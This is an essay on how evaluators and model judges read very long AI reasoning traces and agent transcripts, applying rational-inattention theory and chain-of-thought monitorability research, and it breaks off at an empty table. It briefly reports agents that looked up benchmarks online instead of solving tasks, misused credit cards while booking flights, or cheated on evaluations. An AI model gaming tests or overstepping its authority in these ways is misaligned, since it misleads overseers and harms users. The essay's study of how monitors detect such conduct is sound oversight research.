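# Costly attention and very long reasoning traces in AI evaluation

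## Traces, evaluators and the price of reading

Language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. When they work as agents, calling tools and acting on the results over many steps, they also leave a record of what they did. Evaluators have to consult this text to judge whether the work is sound or whether the system behaved acceptably, and it is now often as long as a book. A person needs hours to read it. A model can read it much faster and for little money, but it can miss things that it would have caught in a shorter text. Evaluators therefore sample, skim, search for keywords, or have a model read the text and report on it, and any of these choices can change the verdict.

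### What the record contains

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before or apart from the answer itself. A transcript is the full record of an agent's run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents: the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Much of a transcript is therefore file listings, web pages and error messages rather than the agent's own prose. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who survey 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, add that a logging tool may also capture timestamps, token counts, costs, permissions, and any plans or rationales the agent states openly. They warn that even a detailed log may lack the evidence an evaluator needs. For some models, the reasoning trace is missing because the developer does not expose it.

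Length here means the number of tokens, the units in which models read and write text. IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans* gives OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

### Who reads it, and for what

An evaluator is the person or program that judges a trace. It may be a researcher, a hired annotator or a model judge, meaning a language model given that task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of several government institutes and research groups, also counts simple programs that search for fixed strings as evaluators. In the guide's own example, agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises, and the team suspected that the models were refusing. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases, but the models phrased their refusals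 in too many ways for a keyword list to catch them, so the team built a model judge.

The reading in that case was for grading. Reading can also show why an agent failed, which a pass rate does not. A failure caused by a refusal or a policy filter, for example, is poor evidence about the agent's skill. When the AI Security Institute went through 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting 71 hacking exercises, it found that one agent had refused in 10% of its attempts and another had set off its provider's policy filter in 30%.

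Developers also read failed runs to find the mistake that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The 50 failed runs it examined had an average of 7.6 errors each, only one of them critical, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. An evaluator who stops at the first visible error will therefore often blame the wrong step. When agents retried the same tasks with guidance based on a diagnosis of the critical error, their success improved by an average of 10.8%.

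Transcripts are also used as training data, so someone has to decide which runs, and which parts of them, a new model should learn to imitate. *TrajLong* (2026) describes two collections of agent runs, each with about 10.5 billion tokens, which is too much text for any human staff to vet line by line. The model learns directly from 22.5% of the tokens in one collection and 9.8% in the other, and the rest serve only as context.

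The last common purpose of reading traces is to check conduct. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wanted to know whether models had cheated on its evaluations. It judged that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, so it used model reviewers to help with the search. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used models to help inspect the logs of 21,730 agent runs and found two behaviors that a final score would not have revealed: some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

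### How long traces are

The reasoning behind a single answer may take only a few thousand tokens, but it can take far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a limit of 128,000 output tokens per response.

Agent runs are longer. The coding agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) produced a median of 36,000 tokens per run. The two collections in *TrajLong* average about 66,000 and 83,000. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 runs by agents developing scientific ideas, has hardly any below 64,000, and nearly 30% exceed 128,000. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected coding sessions averaging 617,000 tokens, and its longest record, from an agent answering research questions, reached 7.5 million. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed an AI research and development evaluation in which agents delegated work to other agents and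 which generated almost 13 million tokens.

These figures are not quite comparable. The *TRAIL* counts are for raw files in JSON, a data format that wraps every message in labels and punctuation. *IdeaTrail* reports 136 million tokens in the wrapped format and 92 million for the message text alone. Models also split text differently, so the coding sessions that average 617,000 tokens under one OpenAI tokenizer average 728,000 under one of Anthropic's. A person reading a "600,000-token" session would probably have a good deal less than 600,000 tokens of text to take in, though still a lot.

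### The reading arithmetic

A trace of 50,000 tokens, which is fairly modest for an agent, is about 37,500 words long. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Reading the trace would take 2.6 hours at the average rate, and between 2.1 and 3.6 hours across the usual range.

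Even this is optimistic, because those rates are for ordinary prose read for understanding. Brysbaert also describes an older scheme by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, which put reading to pass a test at 200 words a minute, skimming at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. Checking someone's reasoning seems closer to reading for a test than to skimming, and at 200 words a minute the same trace takes 3.1 hours. Scanning it takes less than an hour, but the reader finds only the words they were looking for.

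A model can read the same text for well under a dollar. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for November 2026 lists $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, so one pass over 50,000 tokens costs 40 cents or 10 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists $8. A short written verdict from the judge adds only a few cents. Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per trace for 30 to 40 minutes of work, or roughly $19 to $25 an hour. At those wages, a full human reading of the 50,000-token trace costs between $50 and $66, more than a hundred times the price of a pass with Astra.

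The following table extends the sum to some of the lengths above, at 238 words a minute and $8 per million tokens.

| Trace | Tokens | Human reading time | One pass by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median coding run, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* | 36,000 | 1.9 hours | $0.29 |
| Longest run, *IdeaTrail* | 256,000 | 13 hours | $2.05 |
| Mean coding session, Deshpande and colleagues | 617,000 | 32 hours | $4.94 |
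| Whole evaluation, Pilditch and colleagues | 13 million | 680 hours | $104 |

GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens at a time, so the last row's 13 million tokens would have to be split into fourteen or more pieces for it to read them.

The *TRAIL* annotators spent roughly 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The traces from research questions in that collection average 287,000 tokens, or about 215,000 words, so reading one in full in that time would have required a speed of 5,400 to 7,200 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review of speed reading which found that readers lose much of the meaning above 1,000 words a minute. The annotators were experts in software engineering and log debugging, and the study scored models against their labels. Even so, they must have skipped most of the raw text, much of which was presumably wrapping and repetition. Human verdicts on long traces are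 usually based on only part of the text, whether or not anyone chose that part deliberately.

### Scoring an evaluator

To say that one way of reading beats another, one needs a measure of how good the verdicts are. Suppose each trace is either faulty or sound, and the evaluator either flags it or passes it. The catch rate is the share of faulty traces that the evaluator flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that it flags. As an illustration with invented numbers, an evaluator judges 200 traces:

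| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound traces | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The catch rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 18 out of 180, or 10%.

The catch rate is nearly worthless without the false-alarm rate. An evaluator that flags all 200 traces without opening any has a catch rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%. Informedness, also called Youden's J, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for the evaluator in the table and zero for the one that flags everything. Any evaluator that ignores the text scores zero on average, because if it flags a random share p of all traces, it will on average flag a share p of both the faulty and the sound ones. Perfect separation scores 1. Plain accuracy can be high even when an evaluator ignores the text. An evaluator that passes all 200 traces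 catches no faulty ones but is still right about 180 of them, an accuracy of 90%.

Informedness gives missed faults and false alarms fixed weights, although in practice one may matter far more than the other. It also doesn't account for how rare faults are. In the table, only 16 of the 34 flagged traces are faulty, so someone who reads them all will spend more than half the time on sound traces. If each trace has 50,000 tokens, reading all 34 takes about 90 hours.

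Measuring the catch rate also takes a lot of reading. The four missed faults are among 166 traces that the evaluator passed, and someone has to read those traces to find them. Reading all 166 in full would take one person more than 430 hours. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of the cases that an automated judge did not flag. They also recommend using several raters where the fault is a matter of judgement, which multiplies the hours needed.

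### What length costs

Longer traces are more expensive and slower to evaluate, and evaluators judge them less accurately. The relative size of these effects differs between human evaluators and model judges.

The monetary cost is the easiest to calculate because, at a fixed price per token, it is proportional to the number of tokens. It is trivial when a model reads a single trace, but not across a large evaluation. The logs that Kapoor and colleagues released contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Reading them all once at $8 per million tokens would cost $20,000, half of what the team spent on running the agents. Token prices have been falling, so this figure will soon be out of date.

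People are the readers most constrained by time. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a software company's blog post about Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that even non-technical employees would need more than half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents in interactive sessions also spent about 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to answer.

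Lost accuracy is harder to notice than the money or time spent on reading, because no invoice or timesheet records it. An evaluator can read an entire trace and still judge it less accurately than a shorter one. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find the critical error in failed runs, and their average accuracy fell as the runs grew longer. The longer runs also contained more errors that could confuse the models, so this result alone does not prove that length caused the drop.

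Shortening a trace, either by selecting passages or by writing a summary, reliably saves the evaluator time and money, but it could make the verdict more or less accurate. A shorter text may remove distracting material, or it may omit the passage on which the right verdict depended. Economists study such choices as rational inattention, the theory of how decision makers choose how much to learn when learning is costly. Whether to shorten a trace depends on when a longer trace makes the verdict worse and what the evaluator loses by shortening it.

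## A model of an evaluator who pays for attention

Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Recipients then have to divide their attention among more sources than they can take in. Simon did not say in that remark how much attention any one decision deserves.

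The economist Christopher Sims formalized the question in papers of 1998 and 2003, which founded the theory of rational inattention. In his model, a decision maker can learn about anything, as precisely as they like, but can take in only a limited total amount of information. Many later models replace the limit with a cost for each unit of information, called the attention cost, λ.

### Putting a price on information

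The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Its measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible cases and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero for an evaluator that knows the answer, and it is highest when all the cases are equally likely. An evaluator that gives a trace a 10% chance of being faulty has an entropy of 0.325.

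Mutual information is the average fall in entropy between opening the trace and giving the verdict. Write X for the truth about the trace and V for the verdict. Then

I(X; V) = H(X) − H(X | V) = Σ P(x, v) ln [ P(x, v) / (P(x) P(v)) ],

where H(X | V) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows the verdict. If the verdict has nothing to do with the trace, the mutual information is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is worth about 1.44 yes-or-no questions. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, use such questions to justify the measure: if an evaluator learns by asking them at a fixed price each, its expected cost is proportional to the mutual information. An evaluator could also learn things that make no difference to its verdict, but it would be wasting its money.

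The evaluator's problem is to choose how often to give each verdict in each case so as to maximize

E[u(V, X)] − λ · I(X; V),

where u(V, X) is the payoff from verdict V when the truth is X. Nothing in this expression describes which pages the evaluator opens or what it searches for. The theory assumes that it finds the cheapest way to learn whatever it decides to learn.

Matějka and McKay proved that the best strategy has the form

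P(v | x) = P(v) · exp(u(v, x)/λ) / Σ P(w) · exp(u(w, x)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the available verdicts w. This is a version of the logit rule, a standard formula for choices that contain some error. P(v) is how often the evaluator gives verdict v overall, and it has to equal the average of P(v | x) across the cases. When information is nearly free, the evaluator almost always gives the verdict with the highest payoff. As λ rises, the payoffs in the case at hand matter less and the evaluator's prior beliefs matter more. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so the price only means something relative to the stakes.

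### One faulty trace in ten

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one trace in ten is faulty, that a right verdict pays 1 and that a wrong one pays nothing. Let k stand for exp(1/λ) and q for the share of all traces that the evaluator flags. The logit rule gives

catch rate = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

false-alarm rate = q / (q + (1 − q)k).

The share q must also match the rates it produces, so q = 0.1 × catch rate + 0.9 × false-alarm rate. Apart from flagging nothing and flagging everything, the only solution is

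q = (0.1k − 0.9) / (k − 1),

and putting this back into the first formula gives a catch rate of 10qk/(1 + k). At λ = 0.2, for example, k is 148.4, q is 0.0946 and the catch rate is 94%.

| λ | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Right verdicts | Nats bought | Payoff after attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.07% | 99.3% | 0.285 | 0.936 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 0.27% | 96.6% | 0.175 | 0.913 |
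| 0.4 | 26% | 0.24% | 92.4% | 0.057 | 0.902 |
| 0.455 or more | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0.900 |

The formula for q gives a positive value only if k is above 9, which requires λ to be below 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. If λ is higher, the evaluator passes every trace without reading it.

The catch rate falls gradually, to 2.5% at λ = 0.45, and reaches exactly zero at λ = 0.455. Whenever the evaluator reads at all, it ends up with confidence k/(1 + k) in its verdict, whether it flags the trace or passes it. That confidence is 99.3% at λ = 0.2, 92.4% at λ = 0.4 and 90% at λ = 0.455. The evaluator was already 90% sure that the trace was sound before opening it, so at any higher λ it starts out more confident than reading would leave it, and it has no reason to read.

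If half the traces were faulty, the evaluator would start at 50%. Because k/(1 + k) is above 50% for every finite λ, it would always read something. At λ = 0.455, it would catch 90% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 10%. With one fault in ten, the evaluator catches none at the same λ.

As a result, when agents improve, the evaluator reads less, but the traces it passes don't become more reliable until it has stopped reading altogether. At λ = 0.3, 3.4% of the traces it passes are faulty, and this share stays the same if the overall fault rate falls from 10% to 5%. The evaluator stops reading once the overall rate is down to 3.4%.

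Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If a right verdict on a faulty trace is worth 5 and nothing else changes, the evaluator still reads as long as λ is below about 5.4, twelve times the old threshold. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much is lost when a fault is missed, and many evaluations have no stated value for that loss.

Suppose that an expert's full reading of a 50,000-token trace costs $50 and settles the verdict for certain. The reading provides 0.325 nats of information, so λ is about $154 per nat. An evaluator who could buy any amount of information at that price should read nothing unless a right verdict were worth more than about $338.

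### Why padding should do no harm

Adding 100,000 tokens of directory listings to a faulty trace doesn't change the right verdict, the payoffs or the fault rate. The only other quantity in the formulas is λ, so at λ = 0.3 the evaluator catches 68% of the faults with or without the listings. Length has no effect because mutual information measures only how much the evaluator learns about the verdict.

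Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression. Their example has three states of the world, and every action has the same payoff in the first state as in the second. The first two states could represent a short faulty trace and a long faulty trace, and the third a sound trace. A decision maker with mutual-information costs, also called Shannon costs, must behave identically in the first two states. Its behavior must also stay the same if one of the two disappears and the other takes over its probability.

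Caplin, Dean and Leahy also proved a converse. They considered a broad family of cost functions in which the cost of information is the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. Within that family, only Shannon costs, which use entropy, have the property. A model in the family where length matters at a given λ must therefore use a different measure of uncertainty.

*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) traces the property to the way entropy adds up. The uncertainty about which trace one has equals the uncertainty about whether it is faulty plus the average uncertainty left after learning whether it is. An evaluator that treats two kinds of faulty trace differently has partly learned which kind it is looking at, so it has spent attention on information that cannot improve its verdict.

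The expected harm also fails to appear when the evaluator can see a trace's length without spending attention. If longer traces are faulty more often, the evaluator in the model reads them more closely. At λ = 0.4, it catches 26% of faults when one trace in ten is faulty and 68% when one in five is. An evaluator that can ignore text without effort also cannot do worse by receiving more of it, which is roughly Blackwell's theorem.

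If padding alone makes an evaluator less accurate, the basic model with a constant λ does not describe that evaluator. The model is still useful as a benchmark because it separates the attention needed to settle a question from the attention needed to read the text.

### Letting length matter

The quickest way to fix the model is to let λ rise with the length of the trace. If λ were 0.004 for every thousand tokens (another invented number), the evaluator would catch 94% of faults in a trace of 50,000 tokens and 26% in one of 100,000, and it would stop reading at about 114,000. But this assumes the effect that needs explaining. Three other changes give a reason for it.

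The first is a search cost, which the evaluator incurs for each passage it opens, relevant or not. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a general test of costly learning that covers search as well as rational inattention. For example, suppose a trace has n passages, and a faulty trace has its fault in exactly one of them, with each equally likely. The evaluator recognizes the fault when it opens that passage. Opening a passage costs 0.001, and the fault rate and payoffs are as before. Each clean passage slightly raises the chance that the next one contains the fault, so if the trace is worth starting, it is worth continuing. The evaluator therefore either opens nothing or reads until it finds the fault or reaches the end. Reading this way raises the expected payoff by 0.1, before the cost of reading. The expected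 cost is about 0.00095n, slightly below 0.001n because the evaluator can stop when it finds the fault. It will therefore read a trace of 105 passages but pass a trace of 106 without opening any of them.

In this version padding is harmful because every added passage is one more place to look. The all-or-nothing result depends on the evaluator having no idea where the fault is. If some passages are more suspicious than others, it can open those and skip the rest, and anyone who can point it to the right passages can spare it most of the effort. Economists study how to choose what to show such a reader under the name "attention management".

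Another amendment gives information a higher cost when the cases look alike. Walker-Jones argues that telling two black teas apart should be harder than telling water from coffee, but Shannon costs don't allow for this difference. His alternative, Multisource Shannon Entropy, lets some distinctions cost more than others. Other economists group the possible cases into overlapping neighborhoods and assign a higher cost to telling apart cases in the same neighborhood. Trace length can matter in these models because one wrong line changes the appearance of a hundred-line trace more than that of a ten-thousand-line trace. How much harder this makes it to evaluate the longer trace is an empirical question, and an obvious fault, such as a deleted database, may be equally easy to see in both.

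Changing the cost function does not by itself make length matter. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, replaces mutual information with a wider class of measures that lets attention respond more or less strongly to incentives. The wider class also allows an evaluator to become completely certain, which never happens under Shannon costs. But the new measures are still invariant, so padding would still be harmless. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that other information costs can produce many choice rules besides the logit, so choices that don't fit the logit do not by themselves refute rational inattention.

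The third amendment follows Sims (2003) and replaces the price of attention with a fixed capacity C. The evaluator maximizes its expected payoff subject to I(X; V) ≤ C, so higher stakes can redirect its attention but cannot increase the total. With a capacity of 0.175 nats per trace, the evaluator in the example would catch 68% of faults whether a right verdict was worth 1 or 1,000.

Even so, padding does no harm as long as capacity is measured as information about the verdict. Length matters only if the limit is on the amount of text, as with a person's working hours or a model's maximum input. An annotator who spends 40 minutes on a trace and reads at 238 words a minute gets through about 12,700 tokens, which is a quarter of a 50,000-token trace and an eighth of a 100,000-token one. If a fault is equally likely to be anywhere and the annotator picks passages at random, the catch rate falls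 from 25% for the shorter trace to 13% for the longer one. With a limit on text, the catch rate therefore declines gradually as traces get longer, rather than dropping suddenly as it did with the price per passage in the earlier illustration.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the theory on students at two New York universities. The students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. They had no time limit and could count the balls to be certain, but very few did. Their mistakes therefore showed how much effort they were willing to make rather than how much they were able to see.

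One of the four experiments tested whether people adjust their attention at all. Dean and Neligh gave its 28 subjects two sets of questions, in random order. One set offered a safe option and a second option that was slightly better if there were 51 red balls and worse if there were 49, so the subjects had little reason to look closely. The other set added a third option, with a large prize if there were 49. When there were 51, the share choosing the second option was 28% without the third option and 56% with it. If people's attention were fixed, adding an option could not make an existing one more popular. The third option gave the subjects a reason to look closely, and some of them found out that the second option was the best.

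In another experiment, 52 subjects had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for rewards of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Dean and Neligh tested two conditions that follow from any theory of costly attention, whatever its cost function. People must make the best use of what they have learned, and in this task their accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. For 81% of the subjects, they found no significant violation of either condition.

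The first condition can fail. If all correct verdicts are worth the same, an evaluator whose flags are correct only 16 times in 34 does not meet it, because passing those traces would be correct 18 times.

The model with Shannon costs did much worse than the general theory. Under the logit rule, the log odds of a right answer should rise in proportion to the reward, so someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99.99% of the time for 95. Individual results also showed accuracy rising too slowly. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, it rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 cases and significantly faster in only 8. Some people were close to guessing at every reward and others were nearly perfect even at the lowest, so averages alone could have been misleading.

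In the experiment most relevant to the λ example, 54 subjects had to decide, for $10, whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. They knew in advance how likely one of the answers was, and the experiment varied this probability among 50%, 60%, 75% and 85%. A subject who settles for 70% confidence when the odds are even should stop looking when one answer is already 75% likely, just as the evaluator stops once λ passes 0.455. Among the subjects who should have stopped looking, between 27% and 35% always chose the likelier answer, compared with at most 13% of those who should have kept looking. The threshold does seem to exist, but most subjects who had reached it still chose the less likely answer at least once, so real evaluators may not stop as abruptly as the theory implies.

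The last experiment tested invariance under compression, which clearly failed. The 23 subjects had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a dividing line near 50. Under Shannon costs, a screen with 51 should cause no more mistakes than one with 60, because both have the same correct answer. Instead, each extra ball away from 50 raised the chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points. The models that fitted the data best allowed for similar cases being harder to tell apart and for people responding less sharply to rewards.

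If capacity is fixed, meaning people always use the same amount of attention, their accuracy in tasks like these should be the same at every reward. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on data from three earlier studies, with the results below.

| Task | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Telling 49 red balls from 51 | Fixed capacity rejected (p < 0.01) |
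| Judging whether three or four of seven equations are correct | Not rejected (p = 0.38) |
| Judging whether 7-sided or 9-sided shapes are more common among 24 | Rejected at all four levels of difficulty (p < 0.01) |
| Counting 38 to 42 dots | Rejected (p < 0.01) |
| Judging an angle between 35 and 55 degrees | Not rejected (p = 0.54) |

The equations result is weak evidence for fixed capacity, because subjects were already right more than 80% of the time at the lowest reward and had little room to improve. The angles result is more interesting, because looking longer at an angle does not help much, whereas a person who wants to be surer about a number of dots can count again. Caplin, Martin and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity suits tasks like the angles one, where more effort does little to improve accuracy.

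Reading traces probably includes both kinds of task. Finding out whether an agent opened a forbidden file is like counting dots, and paying the evaluator more should help. Judging whether a proof idea is sound may be more like judging an angle if the evaluator lacks expertise. The analogy may not hold for long traces, though, because none of the experiments measured what happens when the material takes hours to read. Everything in them fits on one screen, and Dean and Neligh's subjects typically answered 200 questions in at most an hour and a half, or less than half a minute for each.

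### Applying the model to a language model

Rational inattention could describe a model judge in several senses, even though the judge does not get tired or bored and nobody pays it for its verdicts.

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, trained a simulated manager to set wages. Its reward was its payoff minus an attention penalty, equal to λ times the mutual information between what it observed and what it did. Larger penalties led to simpler and less profitable wage schemes. The framework also allows a separate penalty for each source of information, so a simulated evaluator could be penalized less for reading an agent's comments than for reading its raw tool outputs, or less for checking one of two competing outputs than the other. However, developers do not normally train language models with such a penalty.

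A looser sense of costly attention concerns only behavior. The conditions that Dean and Neligh tested can be checked without knowing what goes on inside the decision maker, so one can apply them to a program. Caplin, Martin and colleagues ran such a test on an algorithm that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with incentives set by the loss function, the score that training tries to minimize. The algorithm's predictions met both conditions for costly learning but failed the test of fixed capacity. This result concerns how much a model learns in training, and does not show that a finished model reads a particular trace more carefully when more is at stake.

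Inside a language model, "attention" is the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model produces the next one. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) shows that the formula for these weights has the same exponential form as the logit rule. Each set of weights solves a problem that trades relevance against an entropy-based term, but this term measures how widely the weights are spread over the tokens, not what the model learns about a verdict. The parameter that corresponds to λ comes from the model's design and stays the same whether or not the verdict matters. The mathematical similarity therefore gives no reason to expect a model judge to save effort on reading as a person does.

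For most model judges, it makes more sense to apply the theory to the operator who runs the judge. The operator decides how much of the trace to send, how many times the judge reads it and how much the judge can reason before giving a verdict. The bill depends on the number of tokens, including those that have no bearing on the verdict, so it is closer to a search cost than to a price on mutual information. The judge is then one of the instruments the operator can buy, and the operator has to measure its catch rate at each length because the theory does not predict it.

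## The case for reading the whole trace

If an operator sends a judge the whole trace, nobody has to guess which passages matter, and no relevant passage is left out. The argument for doing this starts from a theorem about an ideal reader, so its strength depends on how closely real evaluators resemble that reader.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a reader who can ignore material at no cost is never worse off for having more of it. Let Y be the full trace and Z an excerpt or summary of it. Z is a "garbling" of Y if

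P(z | x) = Σ P(z | y) P(y | x),

where x is the truth about the trace and the sum runs over the possible traces y. In words, whoever made Z worked only from the trace and had no other access to the truth. A reader of Y can then expect a payoff at least as high as a reader of Z, whatever the payoffs are and whatever the reader believed beforehand.

A reader of Y can do at least as well as a reader of Z, because they could make the same excerpt by the same rule and give the verdict they would have given on the excerpt alone. Conversely, if Z is not a garbling of Y, then Z is better than Y for some decision. For example, a summarizer that reran the agent's code could include information in the summary that the trace does not contain.

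Suppose 10 of 100 agent runs are faulty. The agent deleted a folder in all 10 of those runs, and also in 20 sound runs where the user had asked for the deletion much earlier. An evaluator that sees only the deletions cannot tell the two groups apart. It can flag all 30 runs and raise 20 false alarms, or pass all 30 and miss 10 faults. It should pass them if a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, and flag them if a missed fault is five times as bad. An evaluator that has the whole record can see which deletions the user requested, so it makes no mistakes in either case.

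An excerpt can leave out later events as well as earlier instructions. Qi and colleagues found that agents often repair their own errors, and an excerpt that stops at the error omits the repair. The whole trace also matters when a verdict depends on something not having happened. To say that an agent never ran its tests, an evaluator needs the whole trace, or a search that could not have missed a test run.

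Costly attention removes the premise that readers can ignore material without effort. They first have to find out that a passage is irrelevant, which can take a person hours. A model can do this for little money. If judging a 50,000-token trace costs 40 cents and one trace in ten is faulty, a judge that got every verdict right would cost $4 for each faulty trace it caught. But real judges make mistakes, and a judge that cannot disregard irrelevant text will be less accurate, however cheap the tokens are.

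### Do longer traces make conduct easier to judge?

The main evidence in favor comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper of December 2025 that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes. Monitorability is how well a judge can predict some property of a model's behavior from what the judge sees, usually the reasoning trace. The tests comprise 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they are of three kinds:

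- Intervention tests change something in the model's input and ask whether the judge can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions and ask which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the judge to predict something about the output that the researchers can measure separately.

The score is g-mean², which in its simplest form is the catch rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. An evaluator with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.72. An evaluator that guesses, flagging half of all traces at random, scores 0.25 on g-mean² but zero on informedness.

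OpenAI ran its models at several levels of reasoning effort and found that judges did better when the models had reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, judges given the reasoning also did much better than those given only actions and final outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the same two results with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge.

Only the comparison between judges bears directly on how much of a trace to read. Longer reasoning contains more evidence, but this doesn't show that an evaluator should read all of it. The system card reports that judges who saw only the reasoning and judges who saw all the messages both beat judges who saw only actions. This shows that leaving out the reasoning is a bad way to save tokens. It is weaker support for sending everything, because the system card groups the first two kinds of judges together.

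If longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, an operator can use more compute to get it. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. A smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute a "monitorability tax". Asking the model a follow-up question about its conduct and showing the judge the reasoning behind its reply also helped, especially when the original trace was short. Showing the judge only the reply helped less.

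In the intervention tests, OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The original analysis kept every problem where the change seemed to have an effect, but about half the problems with no real effect pass that test by luck. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) corrects this by choosing the problems with 60% of the samples and scoring them with the rest. Under the new method, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise. The paper also notes that a trace may lack the relevant information, or may contain it in a form the evaluator cannot understand. Reading more of the trace does not help if the information is missing.

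Two groups outside OpenAI used training to change the length of reasoning and got opposite results. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to reason more briefly. When the judge had to detect that a user's views had swayed an answer, no model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. When it had to detect the influence of a misleading hint in a medical question, most losses were 0.1 or less, but under the tightest length limit all three models lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop was related to how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning, not to how many tokens remained. For example, one model scored 0.49 with longer traces than another that scored 0.83.

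Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens per response. As the limit rose, the model's average g-mean² fell from 0.36 to 0.34 to 0.29, meaning it became harder to monitor, although it solved slightly more problems. They suggest that the longer limits encouraged diffuse and repetitive reasoning. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's finding, because it comes from one very small model and 0.29 is not far above what guessing can achieve. It does suggest that extra tokens help monitoring only if they add useful information.

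Newer models may also reveal less about their reasoning in the same number of tokens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, this is true for most output lengths.

Judges' accuracy also rose with transcript length in *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025), but the longest quarter of its transcripts started at only 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. That is far too short for us to learn much about agent runs.

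### Fluent reasoning and weak judges

A judge may treat reasoning as persuasion instead of evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by showing judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. It sampled 500 questions each from two factual datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH500. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. Ten models judged them, replying "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. Another model had already compared the answers with the reference answers.

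Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. The table shows how well four judges assessed those answers, first without the reasoning and then with it. Agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the truth. The other columns are calculated from the error shares that Tu and colleagues report. They count a wrong answer as faulty and an "uncertain" verdict as a flag.

| Judge | Agreement | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
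|---|---|---|---|---|
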